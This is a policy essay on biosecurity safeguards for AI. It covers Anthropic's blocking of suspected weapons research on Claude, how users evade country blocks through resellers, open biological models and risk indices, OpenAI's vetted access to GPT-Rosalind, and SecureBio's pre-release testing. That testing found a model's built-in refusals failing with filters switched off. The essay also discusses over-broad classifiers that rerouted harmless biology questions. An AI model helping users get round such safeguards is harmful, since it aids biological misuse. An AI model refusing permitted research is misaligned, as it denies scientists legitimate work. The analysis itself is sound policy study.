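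However, this argument assumes that a block works. Suppose turning away an innocent scientist does 1 unit of harm, and a weapons project with Claude's help does 1,000 units more harm than one without it. Blocking all 1,040 projects with military ties then does 990 units of harm. If the block stops every weapons project from getting such help, it prevents 50,000 units, far more than it causes. If 98% of the weapons projects get equivalent help elsewhere, it prevents 1,000 units, barely more than it causes.

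The chikungunya case is a reason to take the second possibility seriously, because the operator regained access within days and could also use other models. Gounder notes that Anthropic did not reveal whether another model answered the requests that Claude refused. If one did, the block mostly moved the research to a company that may not have been monitoring it.

The harm from wrongly blocking scientists is also easy to underestimate because nobody reports it, and threat reports don't include delayed treatments. Chikungunya outbreaks happen mainly in tropical and subtropical countries, so the people harmed by slower research may live far from those who make the rules. Research on how bird flu adapts to mammals could help health authorities recognise a dangerous natural strain early.

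Short of banning a user, a company can refuse one request, allow only a weaker model, ask a human to review the account, or pass what it knows to a government. These responses should require different amounts of evidence. A 5% chance that a scientist is developing a weapon seems enough to refuse help with a dangerous experiment, because the scientist loses fairly little if the suspicion is wrong. It is far too low to justify publicly naming the scientist as a weapons developer. Anthropic's decision to block the research and withhold the names makes sense on this view.

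Banning an account also has a security drawback, because the company can no longer see what the user does. Anthropic argues that early knowledge of worrying research gives governments time to respond. Leaving an account open longer would provide more of that knowledge, but Claude would keep helping the user in the meantime.

### Blocking by country

Concerns about foreign governments and rival AI developers, more than biological weapons, shaped Anthropic's country rules. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that governments such as China's can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. The company also worries that rivals will use Claude to improve their own AI. Before the September 2025 update, businesses in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran were unable to buy Anthropic's services, according to Free Malaysia Today's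 *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). The update extended the ban to organisations more than 50% owned by companies in unsupported regions, wherever those organisations operate.

A rule based on location is a crude test for dangerous biology, since it excludes a paediatrician in Tehran but not an attacker in Texas. It is attractive because a company can apply it without understanding anyone's research. It may also slow down a large state programme.

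The best evidence on whether such rules reduce use by scientists is discouraging, although it is old. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) trained a program to recognise vocabulary typical of early ChatGPT, such as "delve", and applied it to the abstracts of preprints (papers that scientists post before peer review). By August 2023, about 22% of preprints from China showed signs of ChatGPT, compared with 11% from countries where OpenAI allowed it. Use in biology and medicine was 7.9 percentage points higher across all blocked countries than in permitted ones, after adjusting for subject and month.

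Bao and colleagues compared Asian countries where English is not an official language and found that ChatGPT use was still higher in those where it was blocked. This makes it less likely that Chinese scientists simply wanted ChatGPT more, for help with writing in English, and would have used it even more without the block. It does not rule out that explanation, because the countries differ in other ways too.

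The study also measured the use of AI for writing, which is much less worrying than its use for virus research. A scientist who can get a chatbot to polish an abstract may not be able to use a leading model for weeks without losing the account. The data end before OpenAI tightened its regional controls in July 2024, and the study inferred AI use from word choice. It is good evidence that scientists can get around country blocks, but it cannot show how much those blocks now hinder a long research project.

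Resellers may also hinder their customers by accident. Zhang and colleagues tested three resellers and found that a Google model that scored about 84% on a medical test through the official service scored about 37% through them. Almost half of the 24 model offerings that the team checked across the three resellers failed a test of whether the model was the one advertised. If a weapons developer got worse advice this way, that would be a small benefit of the block, but the block would also create a new risk if a legitimate virologist got worse advice about a dangerous experiment. Both might be unaware that the advice was worse.

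Country blocks also have longer-term effects. Free Malaysia Today links the growth of Chinese models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu to the absence of OpenAI products such as ChatGPT from China. American companies can no longer monitor scientists who switch to those models. The blocks therefore become less useful as the alternatives catch up with American models.

### A decision no law required

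Gounder points out that no US law required Anthropic to build its classifier or publish its report. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised the company for catching the cases and making them public, but he criticized the government. He wrote that the company's efforts were voluntary and that no US policy requires developers to assess leading language models or biological AI models for national security risks.

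Inglesby told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for such risks. In September 2026, when they wrote, AI companies and federal officials consulted each other voluntarily. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, complained more sharply to Common Dreams that "we're counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction".

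The criticism is right about the gap, since a careful company can change its policy while a less careful competitor need not have one. The chikungunya platform took advantage of this difference. A common minimum standard would make it harder for users to find a more permissive company under US law, but it would not cover developers in other countries.

But the review Inglesby asks for would cover only part of the problem. Testing a model before release can show whether it could help with dangerous research, but not whether a particular virologist at a particular institute should get that help. Without a further rule, the company would still have to read the grant application and decide.

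Anthropic has an interest in these decisions. It chose which five cases to publish, and WDBO reported that it was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn. The report also supports policies the company already favoured, including programmes that give only approved users access to powerful biological tools. But a company about to sell shares has little to gain from admitting that Claude drafted a worrying grant application in an hour, so the admissions are probably the most reliable part of the report.

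Governments are better placed to judge intent because they can combine a company's records with intelligence about institutions and funding. One possible model is banking, where many countries require banks to report suspicious payments to an authority that sees reports from many banks and can investigate. If AI companies had a similar duty, a private firm would no longer make the final judgement about weapons. But companies that faced penalties for missing a case would report too many, and most of the people they named would be ordinary scientists. The authority would need specialists in each area to sort the reports, and scientists would need a way to challenge mistakes. Neither the companies nor the scientists had such a system in 2026.

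## Biological AI models released for anyone to use

Anthropic could follow the bird flu researcher's questions for weeks because Claude runs on computers the company controls. Many biological AI models leave their developers' control as soon as they are released. The developers, most of them at universities, post code, data or trained weights online, and anyone can then run the model without telling them.

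### Counting the models and rating the risk

The most detailed attempt to rate these models is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published in 2025. Chan and colleagues report that the team found 1,107 tools from 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. Zakaria's (2026) presentation on the method, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, gives a total of 1,131.

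RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* sorts the tools into eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design. It shortlists 367 that might be at the frontier and assesses 57 of them in detail, chosen for a mix of tasks and types of tool. Each tool's score combines its misuse-relevant capabilities with its maturity and availability. The index rates 13 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they need case-by-case follow-up. Several of the Red tools have worrying functions, such as predicting mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity.

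The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) gives two figures based on those 13 tools: 23% of the highest-performing tools (13 of 57) had high misuse potential, and 61.5% of these (8 of 13) were fully open source.

The percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is. If one of those eight tools turned out not to be fully open, the 61.5% would fall to 54%. The 23% does not apply to all 1,107 tools, because the team chose the 57 from among the most advanced. Availability also counts towards the score, so open tools were more likely to be rated red. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, by Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, points out that outsiders cannot check the ratings because the index does not name the 57 tools. Withholding the names is reasonable, since a public list would help attackers find tools to misuse.

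The team also found no correlation between misuse-relevant capability and accessibility. This is probably the index's most useful result, because it separates capability from openness. If developers were holding back the most worrying tools, the more capable ones would be harder to get. However, with only 57 tools, a correlation has to reach about 0.26 to be statistically significant, so the team could have missed a weak tendency to restrict the more capable tools.

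Bengio and colleagues took their figure on safeguards from a different study, which found safeguards on only 3% of 375 biological models. The figure most likely comes from a dataset by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), reported that fewer than 3% of more than 360 models had any safeguard, which would be about ten models. They counted data filtering, risk evaluations, refusals and limits on access as safeguards. Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* gives the dataset's size as 368 models in June 2025 and warns that some important models are probably missing.

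Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, published in February 2026, is a much larger survey that covers models released since September 2024. Researchers searched about 34,000 papers, used language models to pick out the relevant ones and extract details, and found 1,196 biological AI models. People reviewed the 72 most notable models and checked every reported safeguard. These checks would have caught most false reports of a safeguard, but could have missed safeguards that the software overlooked or that developers never wrote about.

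| Study | Models counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Global Risk Index, 2025 | 57 advanced tools | 47 had at least one open component; 13 rated red |
| Global Risk Index, 2025 | 13 red tools | 8 fully open source |
| Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025 | More than 360 | Fewer than 3% had a safeguard |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1,196, including leading language models | 3.2% had a documented safeguard |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | The same survey without leading language models | 1.4%, or about 17 models, had one |

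The two safeguard surveys cover different sets of models, so comparing them doesn't show a trend. Many of these models do tasks such as predicting how well a drug binds to its target and may not need a safeguard, so a low percentage doesn't prove negligence. The number of red tools with safeguards would be more useful, but these figures don't show it.

"Open" can mean that a model's weights, code or training data are published. Bengio and colleagues write that most biological AI tools are open-weight, but Epoch AI found published weights for only about 23% of the models it surveyed. About 58% came with the code to run them and 46% with their training data. The 23% figure may be too low, because Epoch AI counted weights as open only if the paper explicitly mentioned that they were. Missing weights are also less of an obstacle than with a large language model. Most biological models are small,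 so a skilled group with the code and data could often train its own copy.

### Why academics publish their models

Developers release biological AI models partly so that other scientists can check their results, which they cannot properly do without running the model. Many journals and public funders also expect authors to share code and data. When *Nature* published Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024 without the code, many scientists protested. The company released the code that November and let academics apply for the weights.

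Openness also helps a researcher's career, because other people can use and cite the work. About one in five models in Epoch AI's 2026 survey started from an existing model, and 58 of them used ESM-2, an open protein model from Meta. Epoch AI's criteria for a "notable" model include more than 100 citations or more than 1,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and both are hard to get for a model that nobody can download.

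Controlled access, by contrast, takes staff. NTI's *Safeguarding against global catastrophe* summarises a framework in which developers sort tools by risk, offer different levels of access and verify that users are legitimate. A hypothetical laboratory that received 2,000 requests a year and spent half an hour on each would need 1,000 hours, more than half of one person's working year, and the requests might continue after its grant ended. A company can hire someone to do this, but a professor with four doctoral students probably cannot.

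A laboratory can release a model openly without anyone considering the danger. Chan and colleagues think this happens often. Only 2.5% of the models in Epoch AI's survey had a documented risk assessment, and most of those were leading language models.

### Three ways to release a model

Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo designs proteins that bind to a chosen target. Across seven targets, its designs bound 3 to 300 times more strongly than those from earlier methods, according to Chan and colleagues. Only select researchers can use it, so others can't check the company's claims, and the company has to run the access scheme. But the restriction can keep the model from skilled teams and state laboratories as well as amateurs, provided that nobody steals the weights.

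Steph Guerra, lead author of a RAND report on AI and biological weapons, told Axios that many pharmaceutical companies' tools are already restricted because they are proprietary. She is more concerned about open tools and data, including those from universities (Axios, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). But companies keep their tools proprietary for commercial reasons rather than for safety, and may stop restricting them when selling access becomes more profitable. Restricting one model also does little if an open one can do the same job. For example, the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design released RFdiffusion3, a protein-design model, in December 2025 (Teran, *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, 2026).

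The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, published the weights of Evo 2 but designed the training data to exclude viruses known to infect humans. This approach suits developers without staff to vet users, because they do the work once, before release. The exclusion mainly disadvantages scientists who study those viruses, including those developing vaccines, and has little effect on someone working on plant genes.

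Excluding data from Evo 2's training mostly affects people who use the model without modifying it. Later research partly recovered the missing capability, so exclusion makes the capability harder to obtain but doesn't permanently prevent it. It is also unclear how much capability exclusion removes. Living things share ancestry, and *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* raises the possibility that a model learns some of the same patterns from the organisms that remain in its data.

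After a full open release such as ESM-2, the developer has almost no further costs and users pay nothing. If someone misuses the model, the harm falls on members of the public who had no say in the release.

| Choice | Who bears the cost | Whose misuse it could hinder |
|---|---|---|
| Selected users only (AlphaProteo) | Scientists without access, and the company | Anyone without access, unless an open model does the same job |
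| Some data left out, weights published (Evo 2) | Scientists who study the excluded viruses | Mainly people who use the model as released |
| Full open release (ESM-2) | The public, if someone misuses it | Nobody |

The best choice depends partly on who the likely attackers are. Sandbrink predicted in 2023 that biological design tools would mainly help sophisticated actors. If so, excluding data mostly hinders people who are not the main threat, because sophisticated actors are the best placed to work around it. But language models may be changing who can use these tools. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that AI agents could manage the first steps of using them, the only steps the study covered. This could lower the expertise a user needs, and excluding data would then hinder more of the people who might misuse a model.

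### What a developer can see after a download

A developer cannot monitor a downloaded model the way Anthropic monitored use in its 2026 cases, because the model runs on the user's own machine and need not send any data back. The developer doesn't know what the user asked or what the model produced, and has no account to close. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but the developer would rarely learn of a breach. Chan and colleagues therefore consider access control the most consequential safeguard, since monitoring, output screening and withdrawal of access all require the developer to still control the model.

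Keeping a biological model on a server would solve only part of this problem. A protein model may receive only a sequence, so the developer would also need to check who each user is. For a downloaded model, the next good chance to notice a dangerous design may come when somebody orders the DNA.

In Epoch AI's survey, only 3.8% of models were available solely through an interface that the developer could monitor.

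### Openness or targeted limits

One benefit of openness is that independent researchers can test a model. Evo 2's weights are public, and some researchers who tested it found that its sequences did not adequately preserve features of real genomes, such as their long-range organisation. Such findings help biologists and make estimates of the danger more realistic. The test that exposed the weakness in Evo 2's data exclusion also depended on open weights. A developer could give vetted outsiders the same access, but it would then be choosing who tests its model.

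Access is also unequal without open models. Developers in 76 countries have produced biological AI tools, but the 57 advanced ones came from only 24 countries. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's electronics and IT minister, wrote in a foreword to the International AI Safety Report that "responsible openness" is essential for India and the Global South. A small team deciding whom to trust will probably approve a professor at Stanford more readily than one at an unfamiliar university. Interviews for NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) suggested that company safeguards also often restrict benevolent uses of AI agents in biology.

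The defensive argument is probably the strongest. During the Covid-19 pandemic, scientists used protein language models to predict which variants would spread or escape immunity, and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Predicting immune escape is also one of the capabilities that worried the Global Risk Index team, so a rule that kept it from everyone would hinder the people trying to stop the next pandemic.

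Supporters of targeted limits accept most of this. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), write that scientists can do almost all biological research with minimal risk to society. They call for "a scalpel rather than an ax" and want developers to test models before release, starting with capabilities that could help someone create a transmissible, pandemic-capable agent. Toxins and germs that do not spread can also kill many people, but the harm is self-limiting. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an industry brief from the Frontier Model Forum, similarly focuses on design and engineering tools and largely sets aside those for harmless classification or quality control.

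The best argument from those who favor withholding a model is that its developer can still release it later, but cannot recall the weights once they are published. That makes waiting attractive when an untested model might help cause a pandemic. Waiting can also delay the response to a current outbreak if the model could help with it, and it achieves less if another laboratory is about to publish something equivalent. Chan and colleagues consider it unresolved how much an open model adds to what an attacker could already get from published sequences and search tools.

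Both sides could probably accept open release for most of the 1,107 tools. They mainly disagree about models like the 13 red ones. For those, restricting release while giving vaccine and surveillance researchers access seems better than either extreme. The restriction would have to apply to future models, since eight of the 13 are already fully open. Guerra told Axios that most dangerous thresholds "have not yet been crossed". If she is right, there is still some time to set limits.

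Writing a rule that picks out the right models is harder. A 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained primarily on biological sequences if the training used more than 10²³ computing operations. This threshold was easy to apply but a poor guide to danger. Epoch AI finds that data limits biological models more than computing power does, so a small model trained on unusually informative data could be more dangerous than a large one. Pannu and colleagues would judge models by capability instead, and they warn against relying on lists of pathogens for much the same reasons as Evans.

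*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, discusses giving only researchers with relevant expertise unrestricted access to the riskiest tools. But it suggests that governments might do better to start with risk assessments based on published literature and voluntary guidelines written with industry. The European Union's AI Act exempts models used exclusively for scientific research, which leaves many academic developers to decide for themselves what precautions to take.

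### The protein designers' promises

In March 2024, protein-design researchers published voluntary commitments. According to Pannu and colleagues, two of whom are signatories, more than 100 people have signed, many of them academic developers. The signatories promised to evaluate their AI systems for "meaningful safety and security concerns prior to release" and to help develop shared methods for doing so. They also agreed to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders.

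Such evaluations do not appear to have become normal. When Pannu and colleagues wrote their 2025 paper, no outside group had published a biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures. In Epoch AI's later survey, 2.3% of models had a reported risk-related evaluation, and 68% of those were leading language models. That leaves about nine other models, including Evo 2, out of well over a thousand.

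These figures do not prove that the signatories broke their word. Most developers in the survey probably never signed, and some who did may have run tests without publishing them. Because of the word "meaningful", a developer can also decide that a model is too harmless to need a test. A fairer check would be to list the models signatories have released since March 2024 and ask their developers for the evaluations. The names and papers are public, so this would be a fairly small project, but nobody seems to have published such an audit.

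Even developers who want to keep the promise may not know how. Pannu and colleagues found no common approach to evaluating biological models for risk. RAND is developing a calculator that would estimate a model's risk from its characteristics and release plans, and show developers which voluntary safeguards might help. This could allow a laboratory with no security specialist to evaluate its model. The estimate would still depend on developers entering honest answers, and RAND does not intend the calculator as a safety certificate.

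*AI and biosecurity* (2024), a policy paper that shares several authors with the work by Pannu and colleagues, calls voluntary commitments important but argues that they "cannot stand alone". It proposes mandatory national rules for advanced biological models. The low rate of reported evaluations supports that view, but small laboratories would struggle to comply with a legal duty to evaluate unless public money paid for the testing.

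## Vetted access to OpenAI's biology models

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can still choose who uses it. OpenAI does this with GPT-Rosalind, a family of language models for biology and drug research. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced the first version on 16 April, for approved business customers in the United States. Early users included the drug makers Amgen and Moderna. On 11 September, OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide.

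OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the June version of GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI built by giving its general model GPT-5.5 more training in biology. OpenAI also trained it to answer sophisticated biology questions that GPT-5.5 sometimes refuses. On a test based on real laboratory procedures, it scored 63.2%, against 55.8% for GPT-5.5. However, OpenAI did not train it specifically in virology, and on some risk tests it did worse than GPT-5.5 Pro, a general version that uses roughly ten times as much computing. A virologist who gets access may therefore benefit more from having fewer questions refused than from any extra knowledge in the model.

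OpenAI calls vetted access the "primary safeguard" for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. The company's widely available models have automated monitors that can block an unsafe answer in real time, but it released GPT-Rosalind-5.5 without them. The model is still trained to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a weapon.

### Who gets what

People with ordinary accounts get the general models, with their refusals and blocks, and a free plugin that connects them to more than 50 scientific databases and tools. OpenAI said that approved users in an earlier programme for selected institutions could get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but that help with weapons stayed blocked for them too.

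By late 2026 there were several ways to apply for more. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* sets out most of them:

| Route | Who can apply | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations that do biology | General models for approved biological work |
| Rosalind Discovery | Organisations with a business agreement | GPT-Rosalind for everyday research, with stricter monitoring |
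| Rosalind Research | The same organisations, after further review | GPT-Rosalind for frontier biology; a few also get a newer GPT-6 version |
| Rosalind Academic Plan | Laboratories at US universities | GPT-Rosalind in OpenAI's own apps |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Universities, non-profits, government-affiliated teams and smaller companies, worldwide | Free use of GPT-Rosalind for defensive projects |

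OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense in May 2026 for teams that build defences against natural or deliberate outbreaks. Suitable projects include disease modelling, early detection, DNA screening and vaccines. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* tells applicants to explain what they will build, how they will work responsibly and how they will share the results. Alongside the programme, OpenAI gave selected US government bodies and allied partners separate access to the model for approved work on public health and biodefence.

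For ordinary users, Anthropic instead uses a classifier that passes questions about virology, toxicology or molecular design from its Claude Fable 5 model to the less capable Opus 5. At launch, the classifier rerouted almost all biology questions, including many harmless ones. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update cut this rerouting by about 85%, mostly for health and educational questions. Professional biologists benefited less.

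OpenAI built a separate model for vetted biologists. Anthropic instead offers them several of its existing Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards, through its Life Sciences Verification Program. On 27 August, Anthropic said it was also working with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos, its strongest class of models, and had enrolled the first participants. The same day, it offered 10,000 free or discounted seats to scientists around the world. Only a principal investigator (the head of a research group) or equivalent at an academic or non-profit institution could register, and biologists on the plan would still get only Opus-class models.

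### Four steps of vetting

OpenAI first checks identity. The person who fills in the *Request access* form for GPT-Rosalind has to pass a government ID check and provide basic business information. For applicants outside government, OpenAI also verifies the business and does compliance screening. These checks can expose a fake company or a borrowed name and give investigators someone to contact if something goes wrong, but they cannot reveal what the person intends to do. They also cover very few people, because one member applies, a verified owner or administrator gives final approval, and the organisation then chooses its own users.

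The next step is to assess the institution. An applicant for GPT-Rosalind needs a way to report misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, a named person responsible for safety, and "enterprise-grade" security. The terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which cover the general models, include background checks where appropriate and a duty to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. These requirements help to show whether anyone besides the user could notice a problem. But applicants certify much of this themselves, and having a reporting line does not show that a nervous doctoral student would use it. A missing policy is also weak evidence of danger, since such guidelines were reportedly rare even at the Swiss institutes in the 2018 project on misuse.

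OpenAI then checks for a credible use case and, for the general models, that the research fits the institution's mission. A reviewer could easily see that virus research doesn't fit a property company, but it is much harder to judge a project whose dangerous and medical versions involve the same work. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Someone who wanted the toxin for its own sake could submit the same description. Anthropic also had this difficulty with the scientists it blocked in 2026.

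Monitoring starts once customers have access, and it is the only step based on what they do rather than what they promise. OpenAI combines automated classifiers with signals from the whole account, information from the customer and, where available, specialist review. It might notice that a cancer laboratory has begun asking mostly about dangerous viruses. It can then ask for an explanation, narrow the access or end it. With GPT-Rosalind-5.5, though, the user may already have the answer by the time a reviewer sees the question. If the approved project is itself about a dangerous virus, a worrying question may also look like part of the job. And OpenAI, like Anthropic, cannot see what happens in the laboratory.

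### Three applicants

Some invented applicants show how these rules work. The first is a virologist who runs a group of 12 at a large American university. The university has a compliance office, a misconduct hotline and full-time security staff, so it met most of the institutional requirements before she heard of GPT-Rosalind. If it has an enterprise agreement with OpenAI, she asks the administrator for access; otherwise she applies through the Academic Plan. Her university email address is not enough, because approval of one laboratory does not extend to the rest of the university. She will probably get access, mostly because of what her employer has done.

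The second applicant tracks cholera at an institute with eight staff in a low-income country. Until September, she could not have got GPT-Rosalind through the normal commercial route. Now her institute can apply, but it needs a business agreement and has to pay, because the Academic Plan covers only US universities. It must also name someone to oversee safety, and with so few staff that may well be the applicant herself. Rosalind Biodefense suits her better because it is free and open to qualified applicants anywhere, but she would have to write a detailed proposal. OpenAI does not give detailed feedback to applicants it turns down, so if it rejects her because a reviewer could not verify her institute, she may never find out why.

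The third is a biologist who left a drug company and now works alone in rented bench space. He may have more experience than either of the others, but the normal application must come from an organisation, through someone authorised to represent it, and he doesn't belong to one. Registering a company would give OpenAI a business to verify, but he would still have no colleagues, misconduct process or security team. Rosalind Biodefense also accepts "other qualified research teams", which might cover him if he found partners. Otherwise he can use the general models, the plugin and any open biological models he can run himself.

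None of the applicants has done anything suspicious, and the checks would reveal little about their intentions. The larger and wealthier an applicant's employer, the more likely the applicant is to get access.

### What an affiliation is worth

There is a reasonable case for treating the three differently. An employer's name is weak evidence of good intent but better evidence of oversight, because a university has people who can notice odd behaviour, answer OpenAI's questions and cut off a user. An affiliation therefore reduces the risk of a successful attack mainly by raising the chance that someone stops the attempt. Nobody works beside the independent biologist, so OpenAI could judge him only by his messages.

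But approving an institution also means trusting many people whom OpenAI has never checked. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 10,000 biologists would misuse the model. A university with 500 approved users would then have about a 5% chance of including at least one of them, compared with about 0.05% for an institute with five users. The university is no more dangerous per user, and its controls may well be better. But its reputation does not remove the risk from one malicious user among the 500, who would have a real post, a real laboratory and probably a sensible project. That person would pass the first three steps honestly and gain access to a model that refuses less. The remaining protections would be the monitoring, the model's training against weapons requests and any colleague who became suspicious.

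To address this risk, OpenAI requires customers to give access only to people with a legitimate need, keep each person's permissions to a minimum and remove those who no longer need the model. If the university in the example approved 50 people instead of 500, the chance of including someone who would misuse the model would fall to about 0.5%. Such limits seem more useful against insiders than another check on the university's reputation, though they also depend on the university applying them.

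One remedy for the small institute would be to let a larger partner vouch for it. A university that has worked with the cholera researcher for ten years knows far more about her than a business registry could show. OpenAI's rules make this difficult because approval covers only internal work by an organisation's own authorised staff, who may not share their credentials. This stops an approved customer from passing the model on to strangers, but it also means her partners cannot share their access with her. A formal sponsorship, with named users and shared responsibility for misuse, could give her access while still keeping strangers out, although large universities might hesitate to accept the liability.

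### The defenders' case

OpenAI and its partners reply that denying biologists these tools also has a downside. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* argues that the institutions that prevent, detect and respond to biological threats need tools as powerful as the threats. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls for equipping "responsible defenders" while safeguards and governance develop.

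The argument for vetted access is strongest for people whose work requires them to ask about dangerous things. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, one of the first partners, builds software that checks DNA orders by what a sequence does, so the company has to analyse harmful sequences to recognise them. Its co-founder Gary Abel expects GPT-Rosalind to help produce detailed threat assessments. A model that refuses to discuss such sequences would be almost useless to him. Vaccine researchers have the same difficulty, since making a live vaccine means growing the germ it protects against.

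Other partners work on treatments. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which does research for the US government, combines AI with supercomputer simulations and laboratory tests to look for medical countermeasures. Shankar Sundaram, who directs the laboratory's bioresilience work, hopes AI will help scientists pick stronger candidates and connect designs with test results. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine funder, wants to shorten vaccine development to 100 days and was dealing with an Ebola outbreak when the programme began.

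The people who made these statements had just received a tool they wanted, and they were describing hopes rather than results. Abel was "excited to test" the model, and Sundaram wrote that the work "may help". Still, their basic point is hard to dispute.

But the defenders' case does not settle who counts as a defender. The partners OpenAI named at the launch were a specialist biosecurity firm, two large American research laboratories and an international funder. Early detection also depends on people like the cholera researcher, who may be the first to see an unusual cluster of cases. If the purpose is defence, leaving her out weakens security as well as being unfair. OpenAI could publish how many applicants it accepts by country and type of institution. This would show whether Rosalind Biodefense reaches such people, and it would not reveal anything useful to an attacker.

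### Testing by outsiders before release

Vetting controls who uses a model, but it works only if the developer knows what the model will do for the people it lets in. Outside testers can check this, and they too need the developer's permission. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an unusually clear record of how such a check can go:

- **26 October:** OpenAI gave SecureBio access to several versions of the model, some with safeguards switched off.
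- **30 October:** SecureBio reported its preliminary findings, including a weakness in the model's own refusals.
- **6 November:** OpenAI supplied updated versions.
- **13 November:** SecureBio delivered its final report.
- **17 November:** OpenAI released the model.
- **2 December:** SecureBio published a summary for the public.

The weakness appeared when OpenAI's separate biological filters were off. Earlier models tested without the filters had refused every request in one high-risk category, but the new one refused only about 2%. The updated version refused them all. The versions with full safeguards had blocked these requests all along, so a test of the ordinary product would not have revealed the problem.

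The problem was still worth fixing because, as SecureBio points out, a company may switch off the outer filters for vetted users. The model's own refusals are then one of the few barriers left if a customer should not have been approved. Testers with access only to the public version would not have found the problem.

The correction took a week, which is good evidence that outside testing can change a model before its release, but weaker evidence that the underlying problem is gone. OpenAI knew which test the model had failed, and a model can learn to refuse one kind of request without becoming more careful about others. SecureBio had another week with the updated versions. It chose its own methods, with some suggestions from OpenAI on getting the best performance from the model, but it had no power to delay the launch.

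### Who decides who may test

The UK AI Security Institute had usually tested leading models before release, and in May OpenAI listed it among the outside experts it worked closely with. That arrangement came into doubt in September, when *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Neither company had replied to Kelly's questions by 25 September, so the account relies on Politico's unnamed sources.

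A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. A government may reasonably want to be the first to learn what a model built in its own country can do, especially where weapons are concerned. A week's delay for the British institute would do little harm if it could still test the model before release. But the companies had released the new models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, on 22 September. Any British test after that could help with later safeguards, but it would come too late to find flaws before the public had access.

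The UK could not insist, because the testing was voluntary, as was much of SecureBio's work. A company that volunteers for testing can choose the testers, decide which versions they see and for how long, and release the model whatever they find. OpenAI seems to have used this freedom well with GPT-6.2 Astra, but a competitor short of time could give testers only the finished product for two days and still describe it as independently tested.

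Government involvement does not necessarily make the process more predictable. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order for voluntary federal reviews of up to 30 days before models are released. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), OpenAI then restricted GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers whom the administration had approved. OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default". Anthropic had already taken Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them.

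Those decisions were about cybersecurity, but similar decisions about biology would affect biologists in the same way. A directive like the one on foreign nationals would cut off the cholera researcher even if a company had vetted her carefully. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, objected that officials were deciding company by company who got the newest model, without any law, process or oversight.

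A law could settle some of this by naming qualified testers, guaranteeing them a minimum period and requiring companies to provide versions with the safeguards off. It would also need a rule for what happens when a tester finds a serious flaw a few days before launch, since OpenAI's fix for such a flaw in November was voluntary.

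## DNA synthesis screening in the United States

A design is only a string of letters until somebody makes the DNA, whether it comes from a vetted model or one that anyone can download. Most laboratories order their DNA online from a specialist company, so the supplier can check a design without knowing what software produced it.

Some laboratories make DNA on site with a benchtop synthesiser, so screening has to be built into the machine. Biologists can also alter DNA they already have or work from a natural sample, as Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of the journal *Science*'s reporting on the new American policy. Screening is probably better suited to AI designs than to older threats, because no laboratory already has a sample of a protein that a model has just designed.

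### The order and the customer

In the order check, software compares the requested sequence with a database of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous germs or toxins, and an expert reviews any match. The customer check covers whether the buyer exists, works where she says she does and has a plausible use for the material.

A DNA supplier needs to check both the sequence ordered and the customer. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, so a match to a dangerous sequence is weak evidence of bad intent. A supplier that checked only customers would have to trust every verified buyer with any sequence. Under the protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), the main industry group, a reviewer can accept a flagged order, accept it after a closer look at the customer, or refuse it.

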